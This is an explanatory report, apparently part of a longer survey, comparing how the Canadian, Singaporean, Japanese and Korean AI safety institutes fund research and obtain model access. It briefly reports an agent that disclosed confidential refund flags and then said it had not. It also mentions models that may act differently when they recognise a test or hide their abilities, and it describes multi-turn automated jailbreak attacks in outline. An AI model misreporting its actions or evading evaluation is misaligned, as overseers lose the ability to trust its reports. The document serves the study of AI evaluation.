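The federal government did get access to a restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos, in 2026, but through its cyber security agency. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at hacking. On June 2 Solomon confirmed that Canada had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use Mythos to find security weaknesses. According to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026), the access runs through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency.

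This was special access, since ordinary customers could not buy the model at the time. Its purpose was to protect computer systems rather than to study the model's safety. Security teams use Mythos to find flaws in software, then repair them. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. A safety researcher would instead measure how much Mythos helps an unskilled attacker, or check whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The security work could provide useful evidence of what the model can do, but it wouldn't replace those experiments.

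Solomon did not mention the safety institute when he announced the access, and he said he couldn't give details of which companies had Mythos. Anthropic was adding 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and described them only by type, including health care, power, water and government. A Canadian university could be among them, though neither Solomon nor Anthropic mentioned one.

Canada's access also depended on Washington, which banned foreign access after Canada joined and later lifted the ban, as BetaKit reported in July.

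### What reaches a university

None of these arrangements came with a public promise of access for university researchers. Scientific papers are another place to look for such access, because researchers usually thank the organizations that supplied funding, machines or models.

A team with a Catalyst grant from CIFAR published *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) in November. The acknowledgments list funding from CIFAR, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the Communications Security Establishment. They also list resources from Ontario, the federal government and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors, and an academic computing grant from Modal, a cloud company. They don't mention access to a company's model through the Canadian institute.

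The Communications Security Establishment, which is on that list, runs the cyber security centre that has access to Mythos. It helped to fund the researchers' project on safe and secure AI systems, but the acknowledgments do not indicate that it let them use the model. This is only one paper, and its team may not have needed or requested special access. A confidentiality agreement could also have kept such access out of the acknowledgments. Still, the paper is consistent with CIFAR's award announcements, which offer grant holders no special access.

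Researchers may have more success approaching a company directly. Anthropic committed C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) in July 2026. Besides the three national institutes and the University of Toronto, BetaKit lists Université Laval, the University of Saskatchewan and two hospitals, CHEO and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, as partners. Anthropic planned to announce more later.

The universities receive Claude credits. The three institutes are also joining Anthropic's startup program, which could bring more credits to young Canadian companies. Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, called access to Anthropic's models "a powerful accelerant" for Mila researchers' work.

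The credits could greatly help researchers who study rare failures. If each query cost a tenth of a US cent, a laboratory with C$100,000 in credits, 1% of the total commitment, could send about 70 million queries. A failure that happens once in a million queries should then occur about 70 times, enough to estimate its rate with a relative standard error of about 12%. With one year's spending at the compute cap in CIFAR's 2025 Catalyst call, that error would be about 32%.

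The credits are for the "widely used" Claude, and BetaKit's article doesn't mention unreleased models, weights or versions without safeguards.

A company that provides credits also has more control over who does the research. CIFAR's council and outside experts score proposals on criteria with published weights, while Anthropic decides which institutions to support. A professor who needs Anthropic to renew their credits might hesitate to publish unflattering results about Claude. Public money to buy credits from several companies would reduce that dependence.

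### The 2026 agreement with the United Kingdom

Canada's partnership with the United Kingdom could eventually give Canadian scientists another way to access company models. The two governments renewed the partnership on October 13, 2026, and recommitted their safety institutes to working together. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of cooperation.

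The first is technical standards, which the governments want to be compatible so that organizations can recognize and adopt the same good security practices in both countries. The second is information-sharing, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officials might share findings about an unreleased model this way, but a professor without a security clearance probably couldn't read them.

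The third area, technical cooperation, is the most relevant to model access. The regular exchanges will cover AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are still only possibilities. The governments don't name a model to test, set a date for a first evaluation or mention any company that has agreed to take part.

Canada could gain a lot from a coordinated evaluation, because the British institute has more experience testing companies' models. The companies would still have to agree, and Britain's own access was uncertain when the governments renewed the partnership. In September, Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the British institute for testing.

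Staff exchanges might be easier to arrange. A Canadian scientist working at the British institute could perhaps study a company's model under the institute's existing agreements, if the company allowed it. The two governments have not said whether university researchers could take part or only government employees.

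## Singapore: the Digital Trust Centre's grants and research

Singapore's institute is at a university, unlike Canada's. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) runs its own grant competitions for researchers across Singapore. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre shares the institute's technical work with IMDA, the digital economy agency, which also develops baseline policy and deals with other countries' institutes.

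### Funding that predates the safety role

IMDA and the National Research Foundation announced the center's S$50 million in July 2021, almost three years before it became the safety institute. The money was to develop the country's "digital trust capabilities", according to IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). When IMDA chose NTU as the host in June 2022, the minister, Josephine Teo, said the center would work on data sharing and computation, digital identity, and algorithms that evaluate whether systems are trustworthy, according to *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). Only the last of those topics comes close to AI safety.

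The grant started on October 1, 2022. In the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, executive director Lam Kwok Yan describes it as a five-year investment, so it should run until about the end of September 2027, though the center gives no exact end date. In November 2026, the center's home page still listed the S$50 million as its funding and mentioned no later grant. The center's own account doesn't show any new money for the role it took on with the 2024 designation.

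### Two grant competitions

The first competition, for research, was open from June 30 to August 30, 2023. Universities and public research institutes in Singapore could request up to S$2 million for up to three years, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call*. That limit included 30% for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. If the 30% is calculated on direct costs, a team could spend at most about S$1.54 million (S$2 million ÷ 1.3) on the research itself, or about S$513,000 a year over three years.

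Applicants had to explain how their project fit the center's direction, what was new about it, how industry might use it, and why it mattered to digital trust and to Singapore. The call gives no weights for these criteria.

Most of the suggested topics were about protecting data. They included homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and federated learning, which lets several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. AI testing came under "trusted accreditation", which covered hallucination, fairness, explainability and robustness.

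The second competition, for innovation grants, opened on June 17, 2024, less than four weeks after the center became the safety institute. It added a heading, "Safe AI", for risks to society and public safety from frontier models. The Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* included harmful content, disinformation and "value alignment" among its examples. Teams could receive up to S$1 million for 12 months, or about S$769,000 after indirect costs.

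Every team in this round needed a partner company with a presence in Singapore. The grant paid only the university or research institute. The company had to contribute staff time and could also offer equipment, data or cash, and the amount of cash determined who would own the resulting intellectual property. The partner requirement probably ruled out a lot of basic safety research, because few companies have an obvious commercial reason to spend a year on, say, how to detect a model that hides its abilities.

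The innovation call offered more practical help than CIFAR's 2025 Catalyst call. Winners could use the center's sandbox, a secure, high-performance computing environment, and borrow engineers from a common pool, if the center had capacity. The call doesn't mention access to any AI developer's models. A developer that joined as the partner company could have let its own team use an unreleased model, but that wouldn't have helped anyone else.

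Both rounds are at or near their end. The research projects could start in December 2023 and run for three years, and the one-year innovation projects were due to start in February 2025 or later. The center lists no third round of grant calls.

### How many of the projects concern AI safety

The Digital Trust Centre made 17 awards, nine for research and eight for innovation. Its *Grant Calls* lists only each award's title and host institution, so an estimate of how many concern AI safety has to rely on the titles.

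| Main subject, judging by title | Research | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, fairness or reliability of AI | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data sharing | 2 | 4 |
| Identity, blockchain and verifiable computation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

Seven of the 17 projects (41%) concern AI safety in a broad sense. These include work on reducing hallucination in generative AI, testing models for unfairness, and evaluating methods that explain a model's decisions. The other ten include a system for predicting ships' fuel consumption and one for monitoring incidents in preschools without identifying the children. Four projects meet a stricter definition, limited to generative AI, large models and anything labeled "AI safety". No project title mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of human control.

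Safety projects fell from five of nine to two of eight after the center became the safety institute, even though "Safe AI" was now in scope. With so few awards, the drop could be chance. The company requirement is another likely reason, since hospitals, shipping firms and banks have an immediate use for privacy technology.

However, project titles are only a rough guide to the research. One of the seven is a National University of Singapore project called "Blockchain-Enabled AI Safety and Verification Framework". Its grant also supported *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). Robust optimization is a branch of mathematics for making decisions that still work when some of the data are wrong. A tool that helps a language model set up such problems could make planning more reliable, but most people wouldn't call it AI safety research.

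The count could also be too low. One research grant funds work on verifiable computation, which lets someone check that a computer ran a calculation correctly without repeating it. Such methods might one day let an outsider confirm a test result on a closed model without seeing its weights, much as Papernot has suggested in Canada.

Under the funding limits, the seven projects with safety-related titles could have received at most S$12 million including indirect costs, or 24% of the center's S$50 million. All 17 grants together could have cost no more than S$26 million, which left at least S$24 million for the center's own staff, training, engineering and research.

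The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), a public research body, received six awards. NTU, the host university, received five, the National University of Singapore four and Singapore Management University two. Grant holders appear able to publish under their own names and work with other funders. The optimization paper's acknowledgments list Chinese research funding and include a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not those of the Singaporean funders.

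### The institute's own research

When the center became the safety institute, it chose four areas: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance" against the risks of AI-generated material, and governance. Its testing now concentrates on whether models behave safely in different languages and cultures, which it has studied with other countries, and on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The institute also studies effects on people, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the habit of relying on them instead of thinking for oneself.

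The institute doesn't give a headcount. The center aimed to train 100 people in digital trust research and development, and some of them are NTU doctoral students on scholarships from the center. The students on its home page describe work on privacy, security and digital trust. The center also lists NTU's joint laboratories with Mastercard and Ant International as featured partners. Both companies are in payments and are unlikely to provide access to frontier models.

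People outside the institute can sometimes help with its tests. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence organized a challenge in which more than 350 participants from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four language models, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In a 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found that security was inconsistent and that protections in some languages were inadequate, according to a summary that accompanies the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). IMDA and the institute chose the question for these challenges before the participants began looking for failures.

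### Testing whether agents leak data

The institute's most detailed recent study, conducted jointly with the Korean institute, is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether agents can do ordinary office work without revealing sensitive information when nobody is attacking them. Earlier research had mostly looked at attackers who trick an agent into giving up data.

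In one of the 12 scenarios, an agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes also mention that the agent's company might sue the other company. A good agent sends the neutral summary to everyone and the reminder about the possible lawsuit only to its colleagues.

Each institute built its own test environment, with simulated or real email, calendars, files and databases. It then ran three models ten times on every scenario, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the human user and judged each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and others for safety.

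The agents met most of the individual criteria but seldom all of them. About 27% of the 703 runs that finished within the limits were both fully correct and fully safe. One would expect this gap when a task has many criteria, since an agent that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all ten in only about 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰).

Success at the task did not reliably indicate safety. In a delivery scenario, a pushy customer asked for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. Two of the models met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs, but none of their 20 runs was fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion in that scenario and was only slightly less correct. In a refund scenario, an agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on the account and then reported that it had not.

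The two institutes also got different results from the same models. On the six Singaporean scenarios, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Nearly all of it came from correctness, because the model was fully safe in at least 98% of runs in both environments. A score from a single test environment may therefore depend as much on the environment as on the model.

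The same problem was worse in an earlier round. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's blog post *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) covers 11 scenarios and a different set of models. About 19% of the completed runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore's environment, but only 4% in Korea's. In June the overall figures were 29% and 24%. The institutes refined the test design between the two rounds, which may have helped, but they also changed the models.

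The results should also be read with caution because people who checked a tenth of the January runs disagreed with the judge on 6% to 7% of the correctness scores and 18% of the safety scores. The judge often counted an agent's access to sensitive information as a violation even when the agent had disclosed nothing, which would make agents look less safe than they were.

The institutes accessed all three June models, two closed and one open-weight, through programming interfaces. The report doesn't name the models or mention unreleased versions, internal documents or versions with fewer safeguards. A university laboratory could have run the same study with ordinary paid accounts. The institute has published its January scenarios and testing software, so outside researchers can try them on other models. But they can't check the published scores or tell whether a particular product has improved,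 because the models are anonymous.

### Other public funders

Researchers in Singapore can also apply to AI Singapore, a national research program that began in 2017. Its competitions are separate from those of the Digital Trust Centre, but IMDA helps to manage both organizations, according to *Smart Nation and Digital Economy*, a list of programs from the National Research Foundation.

The AI Singapore competition closest to safety policy was the *AI Governance Research Grant Call 2023* (2023). It offered up to S$300,000 to a single lead researcher and up to S$800,000 to a larger team, for up to three years. These limits included indirect costs at 30% of direct costs, which left about S$231,000 or S$615,000 for the research itself. The call favored interdisciplinary projects and invited philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to study questions such as whether labeling AI-generated content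 reduces harm. The Digital Trust Centre's 2023 call had little for these researchers because it was mainly for computer scientists.

AI Singapore's general research calls have been less consistent. The 2022 call offered up to S$5 million over five years and included trustworthy and explainable AI among many topics. The 2024 call offered up to S$1 million over three years and accepted only proposals on misinformation.

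In 2025, AI Singapore and Korea's Institute for Information & Communication Technology Planning & Evaluation, a government research funder, invited proposals for a joint project to detect deepfakes. They planned to choose one team with members in both countries. According to fundsforNGOs, the Singaporean half could receive up to S$1.5 million and the Korean half up to 1.6 billion won, for up to three years. The team had to build a working product, test it in at least three industries, and create datasets that reflect national languages and dialects. In Singapore, only six universities and A*STAR's institutes could apply, while any Korean organization could apply if its consortium included a platform operator. Neither country's safety institute was a funder, so the project is separate from the two institutes' tests of AI agents.

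Singapore has a second S$50 million center, A*STAR's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which is not part of the AI safety institute. The center has that sum over five years to develop tools against online harms, according to Thian in *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*.

Much more money could come from the National AI Research and Development Plan, which the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced in January 2026 with over S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030. The plan will pay for new research centers that will house local and international researchers. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists "responsible AI" as one of the centers' four priority areas. Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, reported that this area includes safeguards against AI risks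 and the protection of AI systems from exploitation.

In its announcement, the ministry doesn't give a separate sum for responsible AI or promise anything to the Digital Trust Centre. If 5% of the S$1 billion went to responsible AI, that would be S$50 million, as much as the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant.

### Agreements with AI companies

The Singaporean government signed several agreements with AI developers in 2026, two of which cover model testing. On June 12, IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety and security tests (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). They also planned to develop test methods together, including for safety in different languages. IMDA argued that early access helps trusted partners strengthen their defenses, but Microsoft did not promise access to any particular model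 in the memorandum. Microsoft sells OpenAI and Anthropic models through its cloud platform, but its other customers can use those too.

Anthropic signed the second agreement, a memorandum with MDDI, on October 14. It covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Michael Sellitto, its head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, as Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. He added that any organization could apply to the company's cyber verification program. A Singaporean university could presumably apply, but it would do so on its own rather than through the safety institute.

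Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. GIC has no stated role in the safety tests, but the government could have to publish unfavorable test results about a company it has invested heavily in. If published evaluations named the models, outsiders could more easily see whether the investment affects the results.

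Google's partnership with Singapore includes work with IMDA on safety benchmarks for several languages and types of media, and tests of agents that operate a computer, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore, six times the Digital Trust Centre's grant, but for other purposes. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* lists these as applied AI, training and wider access for citizens, companies and the public sector.

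Neither Lee nor Koh reports any role for university researchers in the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements. But some academics in Singapore are already part of the institute, so if IMDA obtained an unreleased model, Digital Trust Centre staff at NTU might well help test it. A grant holder at another university would have to approach the company separately, as in Canada.

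## Japan: the partnership with national research institutes

Japan's AI safety institute relies heavily on scientists whom other public bodies already employ. Canada funds professors through CIFAR, and Singapore placed its institute in a university, but the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) set up a partnership with four national research bodies:

- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)
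- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT)
- the National Institute of Informatics (NII)
- RIKEN, which does basic research across the natural sciences

### How the partnership works

The Cabinet Office leads a council of 12 ministries and agencies that reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, then assesses project plans, according to a July presentation by J-AISI (2026). Murakami is also the group chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance company. The secretariat does the daily work from inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

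J-AISI's partnership agreement, *日本ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートパートナーシップ協定*, sets the terms for the research bodies and took effect on August 6, 2024. It provides for joint research and surveys, advice to the institute, and information about the partners' own safety work. The institute and its partners also share the job of publicizing results and dealing with other organizations in Japan and abroad.

An organization can apply at any time, but it needs a recommendation from a ministry. Only IPA, as the founder, is exempt. A university could therefore join if a ministry recommended it, though in July 2026 the only partners were the four research bodies and IPA.

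The agreement has no clause on funding. Partners pay no membership fee, and the secretariat promises to "support" their activities but does not mention grants. Each body presumably pays for its projects from its own budget. IPA could still hire a partner under a separate contract, which it would have to sign itself because it holds the institute's legal rights and obligations.

Partners have considerable control over their research. A partner and the secretariat discuss which of the partner's activities fit the agreement. The steering committee then considers those activities, and the secretariat adds them to a register. The partner keeps the intellectual property in its own work, and the agreement does not require the institute to review papers before publication.

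The rules for confidential information are stricter. Partners may not disclose secrets they learn through the partnership, and they sign separate non-disclosure agreements when necessary. So an NII scientist could publish a dataset freely but would probably need extra permission to see what an AI company had told the AI Safety Institute in confidence.

The secretariat can also appoint a partner's employees as research members who help with the institute's own work. This might be the easiest way for an academic to take part if the institute ever obtained special access to a model, but the agreement doesn't mention such access.

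### Twenty projects, mostly under way already

In September 2025, J-AISI (2025) published a list of 20 partnership projects.

| Body | Projects | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AIST | 3 | Guidelines and standards, evaluation tools, tests for particular industries |
| NICT | 4 | Fact-checking, training data, secure data sharing, research with foreign partners |
| NII | 6 | Safety and misinformation datasets, model evaluations, open Japanese models, automated attacks |
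| RIKEN | 4 | Fair decisions, reliable machine learning, attacks on AI systems, governance of AI in science |
| IPA | 3 | Data quality, digital skills, surveys of AI security |

The secretariat registered 19 of the 20 projects in August and September 2024, within two months of the agreement. Some had begun well before that. NICT announced its consortium on secure data sharing in August 2023, and two of RIKEN's projects cite papers from 2022. The partnership has therefore mostly connected existing research instead of starting new work. The institute itself is a named participant in only one project, on automated attacks.

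In 2018, AIST set up a committee on the quality of machine learning with more than ten companies, and it published its first guidelines in 2020, according to 大岩 (2026), *AIセーフティに関する取り組み*. The committee still meets almost weekly. AIST added guidelines for generative AI in 2025, and under the partnership it is trying to make its guidelines compatible with international standards.

RIKEN's projects are closer to basic science. In one, researchers built an AI system that teaches people to make less biased decisions. Several participants doubted the system was fair, but it still prompted them to reconsider their own criteria. Another team studied how much personal information voice assistant apps collect. The apps run on remote servers, so the team analyzed the apps' conversations and network traffic from outside.

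The list uses a broad definition of safety. NICT has collected about 880 terabytes of web data since 2008 and provides cleaned Japanese text to companies and universities that develop language models. NICT had not removed discriminatory expressions from its largest dataset, which holds 22.9 terabytes. That data could be useful for studying how offensive text affects a model, though the project's stated aim is to help Japan build stronger models. One of IPA's projects covers professional exams and online courses in digital skills.

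### NII's safety dataset

NII's main contribution is AnswerCarefully, a collection of risky questions in Japanese with safe reference answers. Version 2 has 1,800 pairs, of which 1,464 are for training models and 336 for evaluating them. People wrote all the pairs without templates or automatic generation.

Each question-answer pair has labels at three levels, drawn from 5 broad categories, 21 narrower ones and 56 specific harms. For example, one question asks for methods of torture, and the reference answer is a refusal. This pair is labelled "misuse", then participation in illegal acts, then physical violence and abuse. Developers can use the labels to see whether a model fails mainly on, say, violence or fraud.

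Some questions concern problems that a translated English test could easily miss, such as *ore-ore* fraud, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. The answers are also supposed to be helpful where possible, so a good response to a question about the scam might explain how to recognize it.

The evaluation set averages only six questions per specific harm (336 ÷ 56), so one more bad answer would raise a model's failure rate on a typical harm by about 17 percentage points. The set is therefore much better for comparing models overall than for ranking them on a single harm.

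Risky questions alone also can't show whether a model is too cautious, because a model that refused everything would give few harmful answers. NII planned to add "borderline" questions in 2025, which look dangerous but are safe to answer. An example would be a question about how to kill a computer process.

### Three people for every answer

NII had people assess 12 AI systems, both open and closed, to find out how human judgments differ from automatic ones. The systems answered the 183 evaluation questions from AnswerCarefully's first version. Three experienced evaluators judged each answer, and NII had answers re-evaluated when the three disagreed.

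If each system answered every question once, the experiment produced 2,196 answers and 6,588 initial judgments. Having three evaluators judge each answer is a lot of work, but it catches many individual mistakes. If there were only two possible verdicts and each evaluator independently misjudged 10% of the answers, all three would be wrong on 0.1% of answers (0.1³). They would disagree on about 27%, which would need a second look. In practice, evaluators tend to struggle with the same ambiguous answers, so they would share more mistakes than this calculation suggests.

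But more evaluators can't make up for a small number of questions. If a system answered 10% of the 183 questions harmfully, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6% to 14%. Even a system with no harmful answers could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.6% on questions of this kind. An experiment like this can identify a model with poor safeguards, but it is far too small to find the very rare failures that Jiang is studying in Canada.

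The partnership list describes the experiment's design but not its results. NII planned to publish analyses of its 2024 human evaluations in the following fiscal year, which ended in March 2026.

The list describes an automated evaluation on the same 183 questions. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Microsoft's Phi-3 did well. LLM-jp, from an NII project, was the best of the Japanese models. NII warned that its automatic scoring was imperfect. The Singaporean and Korean institutes found the same problem when people checked an AI judge's safety scores.

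LLM-jp may have had another advantage. Its label in the results, "AnswerCarefully x 16", suggests that its developers repeated the dataset's training examples 16 times. The evaluation questions were different but came from the same dataset, so the model had been trained on similar material. Its score may therefore overstate how safely it would answer questions from other sources.

### Universities and open models

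Universities can take part in this work through LLM-jp, a cross-organizational project to develop "fully open" Japanese language models. NII, an inter-university research institute that supports universities across Japan, planned to work on safety with "many other researchers and companies" in 2025. Its automated evaluation included models developed by Tokyo Tech and the Matsuo laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

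With an open-weight model, a university team wouldn't need special access to check whether the repeated training examples explain LLM-jp's score. It could train four copies of the model, one without safety examples and the others with one, four and 16 sets of them. It would then test all four on AnswerCarefully and on questions from an unrelated source. If the score rose only on AnswerCarefully, the model would probably have learned the dataset's style more than a general habit of answering safely.

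The copy with no safety examples would serve much the same purpose as a company's "helpful-only" model. The team could also compare the copies' internal activations to see what the safety training had changed, or publish the retrained models so others could repeat the experiment.

The team would still need compute for several training runs, and its findings might not carry over to closed models. Open models are therefore most useful for developing methods, such as a way to detect shallow safety training, that a company or government institute could later try on closed models.

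NII's other plans depend to varying degrees on access to models. It wanted to build a guardrail, a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs, which researchers can develop without seeing inside the model. NII also collected adversarial prompts, designed to get around a model's safeguards, and planned to publish an analysis of them.

The joint project with the institute goes further by automating the attack. One language model attacks the target model over several turns of conversation, changing its approach after each reply. This can reveal weaknesses that a single question would miss. For example, a model may refuse a request at first but comply when the attacker rephrases it. The project draws on a method that needs only black-box access, so it would also work on closed models. By June 2025, the researchers had surveyed earlier work on such attacks.

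### A small institute in a "special situation"

J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, according to its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report puts the staff of the US center and the European Union's AI Office at about 60 each, and that of the British institute at about 200. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved a plan to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately, which would make it about as large as the US center but less than a third the size of the British institute.

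The institute blames its "special situation" for several difficulties. It is a "virtual organization" that spans many bodies with different rules and computer systems for handling information. Its layers of governance make it hard to act quickly, and limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

The different information rules could greatly affect access to models. A company that agreed to show the institute an unreleased model would want to know who could see it and how they would protect it. A laboratory with a single set of rules can answer that more easily than a network of ministries and research bodies. The partnership gives the institute more scientists to call on, but it may also make companies less willing to share confidential material.

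The institute's main technical product is an open-source evaluation tool, which it released with test data in September 2025. The tool turns the institute's written guides into tests that developers can run, covering toxic output, privacy, fairness and robustness, among other topics. University researchers can download and modify it without applying, but they need their own access to the model they want to test.

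Araujo and colleagues noted that the institute had originally ruled out doing its own research and development, but it now plans to build up its own testing skills. Its annual report includes plans for third-party evaluation of AI and tests of how people could misuse frontier models. By July 2026, its organization chart included an "Evaluation & Research Team" and showed three teams, down from six in March. The institute also takes part in the international network's joint tests. In October, it held its first technical workshop with the Korean institute, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

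Japan's AI Safety Institute has one university research project outside the partnership. It worked with Kyoto University to study how the law should deal with new technologies such as AI, and how conformity assessments, which check whether a product meets set requirements, could provide evidence that a law is working. The annual report doesn't give a budget for the project or explain how the institute chose the university.

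### Who improves the evaluation tool

In October 2025 the institute set up a task force to improve its new tool. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) names 11 member companies:

- NTT, NTT DATA Group and NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS
- Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft
- SB Intuitions, Preferred Networks, Citadel AI and Ridge-i
- Nomura Research Institute

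There were other members that it doesn't name. Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consulting company, ran the task force's secretariat with J-AISI.

No university is on the list of members, but the task force interviewed four outside experts. Two were from Kyoto University: Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor, and Hiroki Habuka, a research professor who also heads a company called Smart Governance. The other two came from an AI governance association and a law firm. The task force interviewed all four for their knowledge of business or law, so the academics had little role in the tool's technical design.

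After trying the tool, the companies said they wanted more ready-made test data for particular uses, including data on Japanese norms, and clearer thresholds for deciding when a system is safe enough. They also found it hard to justify spending on safety because the return is difficult to measure. The experts suggested, among other things, that a company should be able to use its test results as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

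These requests are sensible for companies that want to sell AI products, but a scientist might have chosen other priorities. A university group that studies deceptive models, for instance, would probably care less about legal evidence and more about whether a model detects that it is being tested. Companies also have an interest in tests that their products can pass. Preferred Networks sat on the task force, and NII's automated evaluation had included the company's models.

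The task force also discussed some harder scientific problems. It considered using several AI judges, which could reduce the effect of any one judge's biases. It also discussed white-box evaluation but concluded that this still faced large technical and cost problems. Outsiders could hear about the work at a public meeting in February 2026, which about 100 people attended in person or online. The task force left decisions on new features for the following fiscal year.

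### No grant call in the annual report

J-AISI doesn't appear to run an open grant competition like CIFAR's Catalyst call. Its annual report covers guides, working groups, workshops and agreements but doesn't list a grant competition, and the partnership agreement doesn't provide for one. A Japanese professor can use the institute's tool and NII's dataset, or try to join an LLM-jp project.

The institute has at least two agreements with AI developers, both with American companies. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on October 29, 2025. They agreed to exchange information on how companies can evaluate a model's abilities, limits and risks, according to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The summary doesn't mention access to models.

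The annual report suggests that this agreement hadn't led to testing within its first five months. J-AISI wrote in March 2026 that the British and American institutes were working with companies to evaluate models, and that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" on safety assessments. It probably wouldn't have written this if it were already testing Anthropic's unreleased models.

The second memorandum, with OpenAI, followed on May 29, 2026. It covers safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, including safety questions in particular industries. J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes an exchange of views and best practices and again doesn't mention model access. Neither summary mentions a role for universities or the partner research bodies.

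The annual report lists no similar agreement with a Japanese developer. Several Japanese developers joined the task force, but the summary of its work describes them as testing the institute's tool and doesn't mention them giving the institute special versions of their models. They might be easier to persuade than foreign companies, since they already work with the institute and want tests that suit the Japanese market.

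The government wanted closer ties with developers by June 2026, partly because of the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A draft revision of its AI plan called for more cooperation with AI companies and foreign agencies, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

### Money from other agencies

Other Japanese agencies pay for related work outside the partnership, including the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), which funds industrial research. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) describes a NEDO project that produced guidelines and evaluation protocols to help businesses identify the risks of AI systems and choose countermeasures. The project's subject overlaps with J-AISI's guides, but it was not funded by a J-AISI grant.

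The economy ministry also runs GENIAC, a program that has helped developers of generative AI since February 2024. It helps them get the compute to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, according to 鶴岡 (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*. It also helps them find data and meet other developers. The program is meant to make Japan more competitive in AI, so a team building a safer Japanese model might have a case for support. A professor who only wanted to test an existing model would probably have to find compute elsewhere.

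## Korea: an institute inside ETRI and its consortium

Korea put its safety institute inside a single research body, the government-funded ETRI, whereas Japan spread its safety work across several. The Korean institute's researchers have ETRI email addresses, and its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor at Seoul Women's University before taking the job.

The institute had no law of its own when it opened in November 2024. At the ceremony, Kim told reporters he hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, according to Asia Business Daily. The Act passed, and its Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. Kim's slides *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (2025) list the six tasks in the article:

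- defining and analyzing risks to AI safety
- research on AI safety policy
- research on evaluation criteria and methods
- research on safety technology and standards
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for making AI systems safe under Article 32 of the Act

A university could help with most of these six tasks, but none of them includes funding outside research or a right to inspect a company's model.

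### Thirty researchers, six evaluators

The institute faced criticism over its size from the first day. ETRI had sent it eight people, and the plan was to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The British institute already had about 130 and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year. Asia Business Daily linked the Korean institute's staff shortage to its position inside ETRI.

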